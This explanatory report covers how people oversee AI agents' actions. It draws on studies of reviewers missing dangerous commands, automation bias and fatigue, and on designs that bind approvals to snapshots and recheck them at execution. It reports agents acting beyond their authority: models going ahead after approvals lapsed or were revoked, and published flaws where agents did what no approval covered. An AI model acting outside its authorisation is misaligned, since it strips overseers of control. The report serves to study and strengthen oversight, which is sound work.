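The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if what they caught had been unrelated to what the check caught. A person who reviewed everything the check let through would therefore add little protection at this level of attention. The same person might do better with fewer requests to review, but the study did not test this.

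The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed level.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

With a sample this large, sampling error alone would put the true rate for testers like these between about 11.5% and 15.7%, so chance is not a serious concern. It is less certain whether the result would hold outside the study.

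Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it published the result to support a decision to give the check a larger role. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a useless check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. A fair comparison would need to include how often the check and the testers refused safe commands in the same sessions, which Anthropic does not report.

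The testers were not working on their own projects and might reasonably have assumed that nothing in a practice environment mattered much, so they might have read requests less carefully than developers whose own files were at risk. But people who know they are being evaluated might be more careful than usual. The study cannot show which effect was larger.

The fall from 17% to 5% needs careful interpretation because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The figures therefore compare different people rather than track individuals as they tire. Testers who approve requests without reading them may also reach their 50th request sooner. If the vendor did not assign the dangerous command's position at random, some of the decline could reflect who was still being tested at that point. Anthropic does not describe how the vendor chose the position.

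Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The difference supports the experiment's findings, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because users chose which mode to work in, perhaps based on the task, and an AI model judged how serious the harm was.

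People also let unwanted actions through in a test by researchers outside Anthropic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, users approved most of the overreach actions that the agent carried out under their rules, even though the requests described each action without recommending approval. This result counts only the actions that went ahead, so it doesn't give a catch rate comparable to 13.6%.

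On this evidence, people probably miss many dangerous commands when they approve an agent's actions one by one. The exact figure of 13.6% should not be applied to a developer at work, and especially not to a purchasing reviewer who spends three minutes on each supplier.

### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many click by reflex. The rate alone doesn't show this, because careful reviewers of a reliable agent would also approve most requests. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous and the rest were fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The planted command was more informative because the correct answer was known.

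Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of single permission requests. This suggests that people who approve nearly every command still use their judgment when they review plans. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. Plans are also easier to read than commands and presumably appear less often. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so it is not evidence that people review plans 13 times as carefully.

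Commands can be hard to judge even for a user who is paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, and at least six reports involved both problems. One request was for a short, routine-looking command that runs a setup script, but a user who approves it is approving whatever code the script contains. More time would not help unless the user opened the script.

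People who receive too many requests may stop answering them individually. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warned against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue. If a tired reviewer quickly approved Supplier B 50 times in one afternoon, the purchasing software could learn to treat Supplier B as always acceptable.

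### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish it from *anchoring*, in which people are more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. The purchasing reviewer is exposed to both. A reviewer who first sees B at the top of the screen may spend three minutes looking for reasons to choose B and never consider whether D would be better.

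Automation bias does not require haste or fatigue, so it could affect even the first review of the day. In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare (2013) reports experiments with OPS-USERS in which people who often played video games were more prone to trust the planner too much. Clare tried to raise or lower their trust before the mission, and gamers primed for lower trust achieved 10% better system performance than those primed for higher trust.

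In the first MIT experiment, most operators ignored at least some of the prompts, and they performed worse than the nine who followed them. Those nine examined the plans on schedule and still changed nearly a third of them. It seems more useful for reviewers to look at every recommendation that matters and remain willing to reject it than simply to be more suspicious.

The Anthropic study can't show how much automation bias contributed to its result. A tester who approved the dangerous command may have trusted the agent, failed to read the request, or not cared what happened in a practice environment. Asking testers afterwards what the command would have done might have distinguished between the first two possibilities.

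### Time pressure

Time pressure can shorten a review or lead the reviewer to rely on an easier cue, such as the supplier's name. Mitchell and colleagues connect overload with a preference for quick rules of thumb over slower reasoning. The practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues said that time pressure, trust, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action all affected how closely they examined an agent's work. They were describing their own behaviour, so their answers do not show how many extra mistakes a shorter deadline causes.

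Clare built a computer model of the relationship between effort and performance. In the model, an operator who notices poor results intervenes more often, which normally helps. But once the operator is busy more than 70% of the time, each further intervention helps less. In one simulation, extra effort began to reduce performance when the operator was busy about 80% of the time. The overall loss of search performance was modest. Clare built the overload effect into the model based on earlier research, so the simulation illustrates the effect but does not test it.

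If the 70% threshold held for purchasing, a reviewer should start 14 three-minute reviews an hour instead of 20. With regular batch reviews, the average age of the approval in force would rise from 4.5 minutes to about 5.1. That small increase is worth accepting to give the reviewer some spare attention, though a threshold from vehicle control may not suit a purchasing office.

### Changes that nobody notices

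A reviewer can also miss a change in plain view, which psychologists call *change blindness*. This is most likely when something interrupts the reviewer's view as the change happens. For example, a purchasing reviewer who leaves the ranking to read B's safety certificate may not notice on returning that D has taken B's place.

The MIT experiments created the conditions for this kind of error but did not measure it. Operators had a single screen, so opening the plan comparison hid the map. When they returned to the map, they had to work out what had changed. The green button and the sound signaled a new plan, but operators could miss a movement on the map and perform worse without the researchers knowing why.

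AI agents add to the difficulty because the relevant details are, as Mitchell and colleagues write, "distributed across components that can change or disappear". A reviewer may need to compare the agent's plan, the tools it used and the data it retrieved, and some of these may no longer be on the screen.

Software could highlight the new supplier and state which one it replaced and why. In the quiet market, the purchasing reviewer would see such a notice in fewer than half of all reviews. In the busy market, the reviewer would see an average of three per review, and might learn to ignore them and still miss changes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

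### Speed and repetition

People who receive recommendations quickly usually receive many of them, so it is easy to confuse the effects of speed with those of repetition, even though the two call for different remedies.

| | Speed | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| How it causes errors | The next recommendation arrives before the person has finished with the last | The person stops examining requests after many similar, mostly harmless ones |
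| What would reveal it | Fewer errors when the person has more time for each item | More errors after more requests, even without a deadline |
| Main evidence here | The MIT prompting experiments | The Anthropic study |
| What might help | Longer intervals, more reviewers | Breaks, rotation, fewer routine requests |

The MIT experiments do not completely separate the effects of speed and repetition, because operators who received prompts at a faster pace also received more of them. In a ten-minute mission, an operator prompted every 30 seconds received about 20 prompts, while one prompted every two minutes received about five. A cleaner experiment would give two groups 20 prompts each, with the same number of bad plans hidden among them, but over ten minutes for one group and 40 minutes for the other.

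In the Anthropic study, the dangerous command stayed the same while the tester considered it, and the agent could not proceed until the tester answered. The failure therefore did not come from recommendations changing during the review, though the testers may have wanted to finish quickly. More time to answer would have helped only if they had used it.

Repetition within the session does not explain most of the failure either. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 95% later. Fatigue might explain that increase, but something else caused the high starting rate. The testers may have brought habits from other work, trusted the agent, misunderstood the commands or felt that nothing was at stake. Even if a break every 50 requests restored people to their early performance, they would still approve about 83% of the dangerous commands.

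The purchasing reviewer could face both time pressure and repetition. Each review takes three minutes, but a new ranking arrives every 20 seconds. Freezing the ranking during each review would remove the time pressure, but a reviewer working without pause would still complete 50 reviews in two and a half hours. Adding reviewers would reduce the repetition only if each of them had fewer rankings to check.

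### Does overseeing an agent erode the skill to oversee it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Reliable oversight needs attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the work, and they hold that extended use of AI weakens all three in a way that goes beyond short-term fatigue.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified an *irony of automation*. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare cases when they have to step in. A purchasing reviewer who once compared suppliers personally would recognize a suspicious price. After a year of approving an agent's choices, the reviewer may have lost that ability, and a new employee may never develop it.

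Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of current agents makes matters worse. Users have to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, and the agent's requests arrive when its work calls for them, even if the user's attention is elsewhere. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train their models on them, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which could make later versions even harder to review properly.

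The three parts of the argument have different amounts of support. The Anthropic study is consistent with a loss of attention over one session, with the reservations above, but it can't show a loss of skill over months. Mitchell and colleagues base that claim on research into older forms of automation, users' accounts of their own experience and early studies of AI use. One of those studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from supervising a purchasing agent. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

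Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but reply that a tired reviewer may not read them and that a fluent explanation can increase misplaced trust. A third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that current safety rules still depend on oversight, and that training on users' preferences is unreliable if those users have stopped paying attention.

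Their proposed supports include changes to both the software and the job:

- Reviewers record their own view before seeing the recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- The software checks whatever does not need human judgment, and groups related actions so that a person can review them together.
- The organisation plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and watches for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
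- Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- Nobody reviews an action from which they stand to benefit, and managers do not reward reviewers for the number of approvals.

Planted errors seem especially useful because they test whether reviewers notice mistakes, which an approval rate doesn't measure. The purchasing company could occasionally show a reviewer a supplier with an expired certificate, block the order automatically and record whether the reviewer noticed. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to perform well on the measure without reviewing any better. For example, a reviewer who knows that the planted errors always concern certificates might check only certificates.

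Supports that require more thought also slow the review. Suppose a question before each approval adds one minute to the purchasing reviewer's three. In the quiet market, the chance that the top supplier stays the same throughout the review falls from 55% to 45%. The reviewer may decide more carefully, but the ranking is more likely to be out of date. The question would add less delay if the reviewer answered it before the ranking appeared, for example by writing down at the start of the day the highest acceptable price and the certificates a supplier must hold. Breaks and practice without AI don't cause this delay, as long as somebody else covers the reviews in the meantime.

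## Tying an approval to a snapshot

Extra thought makes a review more careful, but the data it relies on is older by the time the review ends. The company can reduce this problem by letting the reviewer study a frozen snapshot for as long as needed, then having software check, at the moment of the order, that the facts behind the approval still hold. Software can read a price in milliseconds, so this check can use current data even when the human judgment is several minutes old.

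### From snapshot to order

For an order from Supplier B, the procedure has six steps:

1. At 11:55 the software saves the recommendation, 1,000 units from B at £10 each. The agent keeps ranking suppliers, but the saved copy stays the same.
2. The software records the facts on which the approval will depend, such as B's price, its stock and the expiry date of its safety certificate, with the time it read each one.
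3. The reviewer sees the saved copy and those facts, and nothing newer.
4. If the reviewer approves, the software issues an approval for this one order, valid until a stated time.
5. When the agent is ready to order, the software reads the same facts again and compares them with the record.
6. If they match, the order goes out and uses up the approval. If they don't, the order returns to the reviewer with the changes marked.

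The reviewer and the software work from the same saved copy, so a click at 11:58 can't count as approval of D just because D reached the top at 11:57. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) requires this in its design for agent workflows. The review screen must display the stored evidence, and the record must include the version of the software that displayed it, so an auditor can later reconstruct what the reviewer saw.

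*Loop Engineering* (2026), a design for coordinating coding agents, represents the approval in step four as a "consumable receipt". The receipt names the approver, the action, its target, the version the person approved, the scope and the time of issue, and shows whether anyone has used it. It is valid only if all of these conditions hold:

- the approver is on the list of people allowed to approve;
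- the target is the one on the receipt;
- the current version is the one on the receipt;
- the action falls within the scope;
- nobody has used the receipt before;
- the receipt has not expired, and nothing has happened that cancels it.

Making each approval single-use stops the agent from ordering 1,000 units twice on one click. The expiry covers facts that the software cannot recheck. If the reviewer phoned B and heard that a threatened strike was unlikely, no database will show when that stops being true, so somebody has to set a deadline, perhaps based on an estimated validity horizon.

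Software usually compares versions with a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the content that in practice changes whenever the content does. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes software that computes one hash from an action's important details at approval and another from the action about to run, and refuses the action if they differ. Requiring an exact match makes sense for the supplier, price and quantity on an order, because the agent should not change them after approval. It makes less sense for facts about the market, where a penny's difference may not matter.

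This works only if orders cannot bypass the check. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore give the credential for the final action only to the checking software. Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, tested a similar arrangement on one local system. When every action had to pass the check, 18 permitted commands produced 18 effects. In versions where a component could also act directly, eight more effects occurred outside the check. A comparison of records found all eight, but only after they had occurred.

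### Why the last check and the action must be inseparable

Suppose the software confirms at 11:59:00 that B charges £10, then sends the order two seconds later. If B raises its price in those two seconds, the order is based on an outdated price despite the check. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) judged that 56 of 66 realistic tasks for AI agents, such as handling email or bank payments, contained a step that relied on an earlier reading staying true. In one test environment, an agent took 1.70 seconds on average to get from the reading to the step that relied on it, because it stopped to interpret the result. When the researchers combined the two steps into one tool, the gap fell to 0.07 seconds. In the busy purchasing market, the top supplier has about a 2.8% chance of changing within 1.70 seconds and about 0.1%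 within 0.07 seconds.

A shorter gap makes a change less likely, but only an *atomic* operation, which nothing else can interrupt, rules it out. A database can do this by locking the relevant rows while it checks them and writes the result. The manufacturer can't lock B's prices, because they are on B's computers, but it could send an order for "1,000 units at £10, or nothing", so that B's system checks the price and accepts the order in one operation.

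That works for one fact with one owner. But if the reviewer approved B as the best certified supplier of the five, no single system can check everything at once, because the certificate belongs to its issuer and D's price belongs to D. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) offers a partial solution for when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. The first service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for that exact change, and the second uses it up in the same operation as the change. Salas accepts a small remaining gap. Once the central service has checked a proposal and recorded the decision, a later change does not reverse it. The exposure lasts only as long as it takes to send the action, rather than as long as the agent took to prepare it.

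The facts also have to belong to the same approval. Suppose the reviewer approves B at £10, and B then raises its price to £10.40. The reviewer approves the new price but then withdraws that second approval. The first approval is still live, and the record of the second contains the current price. Software that checks separately for a live approval and a current price will find both and place an order at £10.40, which no live approval covers. Santos-Grueiro avoids this by requiring one complete justification in which every part refers to the same approval.

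### Why the agent should not do the checking

Telling the agent to look again before it acts would be simpler but may not work, because an agent that can check for changes won't necessarily do so. Santos-Grueiro tested five AI models whose instructions stated when they were authorised to act. When the software notified them in time of a change, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change.

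A check in the software that carries out the action is more reliable. In one set of coding tasks, somebody had silently revoked the approval to publish. The GPT, Fable and Sonnet models published all 12 times when the software checked only that the files were unchanged, and never when it also checked the approval. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agent published to a test site for which it had separate permission, so a refusal need not end the work. The check added less than a thousandth of a second in most of the tests.

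*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) reports a similar comparison for agents recovering from a failed step. Software that relied on the original authorisation allowed all 112 scripted operations whose authority had lapsed or could no longer be confirmed. Software that requested authorisation again before each sensitive operation refused all 112 and completed all 32 legitimate recoveries, including 16 that first needed fresh evidence.

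Products don't always include this check. According to Santos-Grueiro, two widely used frameworks for building agents, LangChain and OpenHands, run an approved action without rereading the approval or the outside facts. Santos-Grueiro also found 17 published security notices for flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed, such as a script that someone had rewritten. The notices show that the fault occurs in real products, but not how often.

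### The same check in everyday software

Programmers have long used snapshot approvals. On GitHub, a site where teams share code, a developer submits a change as a *pull request*, and a colleague approves it before it joins the main code. A team can have GitHub dismiss the approval if the developer then adds to the change. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* explains that otherwise the code that goes in may differ from the code the colleague reviewed.

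GitHub extended the rule in *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023). GitHub now also dismisses an approval if the *merge base* (the version of the shared code from which the change starts) changes after the review, even if the developer's own work stays the same. An approval also counts only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it.

The stricter rule can require many repeat reviews. Bazarova, in *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my pipeline*, describes teams that approve several pull requests and then merge the first, which voids the approvals of all the rest. A team that approves ten requests together and re-approves the remainder after each merge does 55 reviews, compared with ten if it reviews each request just before merging it. Teams should therefore avoid accumulating approvals before they can use them.

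Terraform, a tool for setting up servers and networks, ties each saved plan to a snapshot of the system's state. An engineer can save a plan, have someone inspect it and apply it later. The plan file contains a serial number that goes up with each new snapshot and an identifier for the series of snapshots, according to a forum reply under *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. Both must exactly match the current state when the engineer applies the plan. Otherwise Terraform rejects the plan and reports that "the state was changed by another operation after the plan was created". In effect, each plan works only once, because applying it changes the state. In *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user got the same message when trying to reread a plan that was already running, probably because the plan's first steps had changed the state.

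Terraform's test can reject a plan after a trivial change, because it checks only whether two snapshots are identical. A reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* calls it "pretty low-level" for this reason. The test can also miss changes, because it compares Terraform's own records, and the serial number stays the same when an engineer alters a server by hand.

The general method comes from databases and is called *optimistic concurrency control*, which Kung and Robinson described in 1981. A program reads what it needs without locking anything and keeps a list of what it read. Before writing its result, it checks whether another program has changed anything on the list, and starts again if so. Salas applies this method to AI agents and extends the list to include the company's policies and the models, instructions and tools that produced the proposal. If an engineer replaced the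 model behind the supplier ranking during a review, this check would catch a change that the reviewer would probably miss.

The method is called optimistic because it suits cases where conflicts are rare and starting again wastes little work. A database program may lose a few milliseconds when it starts again, but the purchasing reviewer loses up to three minutes of work.

### Three designs for AI agents

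Three designs from September and October 2026 check different things at the last moment. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) check that the action is still the one the user approved. They built a browser in which an AI agent fills in forms and makes payments for the user. Before anything irreversible, trusted software reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form itself, not from the agent's description, and shows them on a card that the web page can't alter. If the user approves, the software compares the recipient and amount in the outgoing request with those on the card. Any difference other than spacing or capitalization cancels the action and brings up the card again.

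In 24 test scenarios run with several AI models, 68% to 100% of attempts to misdirect the agent succeeded without the card, and none did with it. The agent completed 78% of legitimate tasks, and the card never wrongly blocked one. But software stood in for the user, so the results depend on a user who reads the card. The testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and people like them might approve many of these cards too. The design also doesn't cover the facts behind an approval, so if B's certificate lapsed after the click, the payment would still match the card.

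*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, which also checks the result. In the paper's example, a company approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". EffectMatch ties this approval to the current state of the task, the version of the plan and a single attempt, so the approval lapses if the company blocklists the vendor in the meantime. EffectMatch then makes the change provisionally and lists everything that changed in the database. If an automatic rule has also created a notification that nobody approved, EffectMatch finds two changes where the approval allows one, and reverses both. It locks the relevant tables until it has saved or reversed the changes, so the check and the action happen as a single operation. It uses up the approval before the first step, so a crash can't lead to a second payment.

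The researchers ran 206 business tasks three times each. When they made the software skip a step, direct execution saved a wrong result in 354 of 618 runs. A system that discarded its work after any error message saved 138 wrong results, and EffectMatch saved none. When nothing went wrong, EffectMatch kept all 618 correct results. The researchers took the expected results from earlier clean runs, but in an office somebody would have to specify them. On a sample of 18 tasks, the extra checking took a median of about a thousandth of a second, which is negligible compared with a three-minute review.

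One part of the study shows why reviewing the proposal more carefully would not be enough. It used 38 pairs of tasks that looked identical before execution, but one task in each pair had a hidden side effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewing them before execution, approved eight of the harmless versions and therefore eight of the harmful ones. No reviewer could have told the versions apart at that stage, because the difference appeared only when the action ran. However, EffectMatch can hold back a change only on systems that allow provisional changes. Once an order has been sent to Supplier B, EffectMatch can only compare the result afterwards and stop any work that depends on it.

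Bhadane and colleagues check the facts on which the approval rested. Their insurance claim shows how this works step by step:

1. An agent that may approve claims below $5,000 approves one at $4,800. The controller, the software that permits or blocks payments, stores the amount, the limit, the agent's authority, the evidence and the version of the rules.
2. A revised estimate of $7,200 arrives. The amount is one of the stored facts, so the controller marks the approval as outdated and decides the case again.
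3. The new amount needs a senior reviewer, so the controller sends the claim to one and the payment waits.
4. If the senior reviewer approves, the controller checks all the requirements again before allowing payment.
5. Just before the payment, the software confirms that this permission is still current. No new event can enter the record between that check and the sending of the payment.

Bhadane and colleagues point out that a simple rule against paying more than $5,000 without senior approval would also have stopped this payment. Their design also records which approval somebody tried to use, what it was based on and when it lapsed. This record is more useful when no number crosses a limit, such as when an inspector reports another fault in a building.

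In the 42 scripted cases, the controller identified all 15 approvals that had gone out of date. It held 14 of the actions and compensated for the one that was already under way when the facts changed. But it also made more work for people, raising the number of actions sent to a human from five to 14 out of 43.

Those numbers are weak evidence of what would happen at a real insurer, because the researchers scripted the cases without a live agent, put failures in 27 of them, and compared the controller with a system that never rechecked anything. Two of the four researchers list email addresses at RunCtrl, a firm that may have a commercial interest in runtime control. The rise in human work seems the result most likely to carry over, because somebody has to decide most of the cases the check sends back.

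| Design | Compared just before acting or saving | Purchasing error it would catch | Error it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable Action Card | The recipient and amount with those approved | The order goes to D after approval of B | B's certificate has lapsed |
| EffectMatch | The actual changes with the approved ones, and the state of the task | The order also creates a second, unapproved entry in the company's accounts | Unwanted changes in B's own systems, until after the order |
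| State-bound control | The facts behind the approval with the current record | B's certificate has lapsed | A change in a fact that nobody listed or that has not reached the record |

### When every change voids the approval

If the reviewer must start again after every change, the review may take very long to finish. Suppose changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the software tells the reviewer at once so that the next attempt can begin. An attempt succeeds if nothing changes for the whole review time r, which has probability e^(−λr). On average an attempt lasts (1 − e^(−λr))/λ, which is less than r because some attempts end early. For a three-minute review, that is about 2.3 minutes in the quiet market and just under one minute in the busy one. If E is the expected total time, then

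**E = (1 − e^(−λr))/λ + (1 − e^(−λr)) × E**

The first term is the current attempt, and the second is the chance of having to start again multiplied by the expected time from that point. Solving for E gives

**E = (e^(λr) − 1)/λ**

For a three-minute review, the expected time is about four minutes in the quiet market and 19 in the busy one. If the reviewer learns of a change only at the final check, every failed attempt takes the full three minutes, and the expected time becomes r × e^(λr).

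| What voids the approval | Told of changes at once | Told only at the final check |
|---|---|---|
| A new top supplier, quiet market | 4.1 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| A new top supplier, busy market | 19 minutes | 60 minutes |
| A change in B's own offer, once an hour on average | 3.1 minutes | 3.2 minutes |

An immediate notice therefore saves about 40 minutes in the busy market. For the same reason, Salas recommends such notices for AI agents. They don't replace the final check, because a notice can arrive late.

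A delay after the click also lengthens the expected time. If the order is sent a minute after the approval, four minutes must pass without a change instead of three, and the expected time in the busy market rises from 19 minutes to 54. Real changes come in bursts. During a burst of two changes a minute, the formula gives more than three hours, so the reviewer would do better to wait until the burst ends.

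Moving slow checks out of the repeated part of the review saves the most time. Salas suggests *checkpoints*, from which an agent can resume without redoing everything. The purchasing reviewer could check the certificates of all five suppliers in the morning, then check only prices and stock for each order. If the check for each order takes one minute, the expected time in the busy market is 1.7 minutes. The final check must then include the certificates, because the reviewer looked at them hours earlier.

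### Which changes should count

The table points to another solution, voiding the approval only when something relevant changes. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) begins with a case in which nothing appears out of date. One agent writes a plan to ship an order. The customer then cancels, but nobody rewrites the plan. A second agent retrieves the latest requirement and the latest plan, and ships the goods.

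To catch this mistake, the software has to compare the current requirement with the one the first agent used to make the plan. Checking that each item is the latest version is not enough. Similarly, in purchasing, current prices on a screen don't show that an approval given at 11:58 was based on those prices.

Chen and colleagues built PlanFence, which stores each plan with a link to the facts behind it. Before an important action, it requests the current version of each relevant fact from that fact's owner. If one has changed, it requests a new plan and checks again. If another relevant fact has changed by then, it blocks the action. In 30 trials with five cooperating agents, the researchers changed a requirement after planning. A system that only refreshed its data acted on the old plan all 30 times, while PlanFence completed all 30 tasks correctly.

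They then let facts keep changing while the agent replanned. With two relevant changes a second and a two-second delay for replanning, PlanFence blocked all 30 trials. When unrelated facts changed at the same rate, it completed all 30. The random model gives a similar result, since the chance of two seconds without a relevant change is e^(−4), or under 2%. The outcome depends on how often the listed facts change, so an approval that depends on few facts can still go through in a busy market.

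Chen and colleagues leave it to the application's developers to write the list. They note that listing everything the planner saw is safe but causes more replanning and blocking. Even a complete list does not guarantee a good decision. In a control test with nothing out of date, two of the 30 recorded decisions were still wrong.

Programmers disagree about which changes should cancel the approval of a code review. Graphite's *dismiss-stale-approvals* tool dismisses an approval only if the developer's own change differs from the version the colleague approved. This would spare the teams Bazarova describes most of their repeated reviews. But the same code can behave differently if someone else has rewritten a function it relies on, and GitHub's stricter rule covers that case.

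The designs also disagree about facts that return to their old values and rules that change during a review. In the design by Bhadane and colleagues, a lapsed approval stays lapsed. Bindschaedler and colleagues let the software reuse an earlier decision, with a new record each time, if the new evidence matches the old apart from minor differences in format, the rules are the same and the reviewer's authority is still valid. If B leaves the top of the ranking and returns with identical facts, reusing the decision could save a review. But a fact outside the comparison may have changed, so reuse suits prices better than batches of stock.

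Suppose the company decides at 11:57 that orders above £9,000 need two approvals. Bindschaedler and colleagues fix the rules at the start, so the £10,000 order from B would go ahead with one approval. Salas would reject it and start again under the new rule. Fixed rules are fairer to the reviewer and let the work finish, but a rule tightened because the old one was dangerous should apply immediately. Whoever changes a rule should therefore say whether it covers orders already under review.

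### An approval that has become worse and one that has become wrong

If D cuts its price to £9.50 after the reviewer approves B at £10, the approval becomes worse because buying 1,000 units from B now costs the company £500 more than buying them from D. B still offers what the reviewer accepted, though. A lapse in B's certificate would make the approval wrong, because the reviewer would no longer accept B at any price. Research on automated planning, which Chen and colleagues cite, similarly distinguishes monitoring whether a plan is still valid from monitoring whether it is still the best available.

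An approval that has become wrong should always go back for review. Whether one that has only become worse should go back depends on how long the review would take. In the busy market, approving a supplier that stays on top throughout the review takes 19 minutes on average, and a minute later that supplier will probably have lost its place. Approving B's own offer takes about three minutes. The company should usually accept a slightly worse supplier unless the savings from switching are large. The reviewer can set the boundary in advance, as with the earlier rule that an approval of B stands unless another qualified supplier is more than 3% cheaper.

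A change in a rival's offer usually just makes the approved supplier a worse choice, but a change in the approved supplier's own details can mean the approval no longer applies. If B raises its price to £10.40, the order should stop even if B is still the cheapest, because the reviewer agreed to £10. If B lowers its price to £9.80, an exact comparison would stop the order too, though nobody would object to paying less. The reviewer can prevent this by approving "at most £10" instead of "£10". A very low price may still be a data error or a sign of poor quality, so a minimum would be sensible too.

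## Approving limits in advance

A reviewer can approve a price of "at most £10" instead of "£10". If the reviewer also sets limits on the supplier, the delivery date and the rest of the order, the agent may choose within those limits however often the ranking changes.

### Limit orders

Investors have long approved trades by setting limits in advance. An investor who wants 1,000 shares can place a *market order*, which buys at whatever price sellers are asking, or a *limit order*, which sets the highest price the investor will pay. A limit order also has a quantity and an expiry, such as the end of the day. If the limit is £10.20 and somebody is selling at £10.05, the investor pays £10.05. If nobody sells at £10.20 or less before the order expires, the investor buys nothing.

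With a limit order, the investor decides once, and the price can change any number of times before the trade. However, the trade may never happen. A market order will almost certainly go through, but the investor has agreed to trade at the current price without knowing what it will be.

The quantity in a limit order is a total. A broker with an order for 1,000 shares may buy 300 from one seller and 700 from another but must then stop, so the broker's software has to count what it has already bought.

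### Limits for the purchasing agent

At 11:55 the reviewer could approve an order for 1,000 units from any vetted supplier, at no more than £10.20 a unit, with delivery within seven days. The approval is valid for one use within 30 minutes.

| Limit | What the software checks | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Any vetted supplier | The supplier's name and certificate | An order from a firm nobody has examined |
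| At most £10.20 a unit | The price in the order | Overpaying |
| Delivery within seven days | The date the supplier promises | A late delivery, if the supplier keeps its promise |
| Valid for 30 minutes | The clock | An order under outdated limits |
| One use | Whether an order has already used the approval | A second 1,000 units |

Suppose A, B and D are the vetted suppliers. If B raises its price to £10.15, the agent may still buy from B. If B raises it to £10.40, the agent can buy from A or D instead. In the busy market, the top supplier changes about 30 times in half an hour, and the reviewer doesn't have to review any of those changes.

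Approving several suppliers also makes it more likely that the agent can use the approval. If each of the three meets the limits 80% of the time, the agent could use an approval of B alone 80% of the time. It could use an approval of all three 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³) if their offers vary independently. In practice, a rise in the cost of raw materials would affect all three at once, so the true figure would be between 80% and 99.2%.

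The reviewer must be willing to accept the worst order these limits allow, which costs £10,200 and arrives on the seventh day. The agent could also choose badly within the limits, for example by paying A £10.20 a unit while D was asking £9.50, which would waste £700. The reviewer could prevent this by requiring the agent to choose the cheapest supplier that meets the other limits.

### A specific cart or an intent to buy

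The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in September 2025 for purchases by AI agents, lets users approve either a specific order or a set of limits. It records what the user has authorised in digitally signed "mandates". *Agents of Commerce* describes an early version, in which a "cart mandate" covered a particular purchase and an "intent mandate" set rules for a future one. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses *closed* and *open* mandates instead. One mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, and another covers the payment and goes to the firms that handle it.

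When the user is present, the merchant signs a final checkout with the items and the price. The user sees this checkout on a screen that no language model controls and signs a closed mandate. A hash ties the mandate to that checkout, so it can't authorise a different checkout. In the purchasing example, the user would be approving a named option.

A user who won't be present signs an open mandate that contains only constraints. The agent later assembles a cart and signs the closed mandate with its own key. The merchant and the payment firms check the purchase against the user's constraints before it goes through. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100.

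The standard constraints cover most of the purchasing reviewer's limits. They can restrict the merchants, the items, the quantity, the total amount and the date of payment. None covers the unit price, but the reviewer can get the same result by fixing the quantity at 1,000 and capping the total at £10,200. None covers delivery time either. AP2 lets developers define a new constraint for it, but this would work only if the supplier's software supported it.

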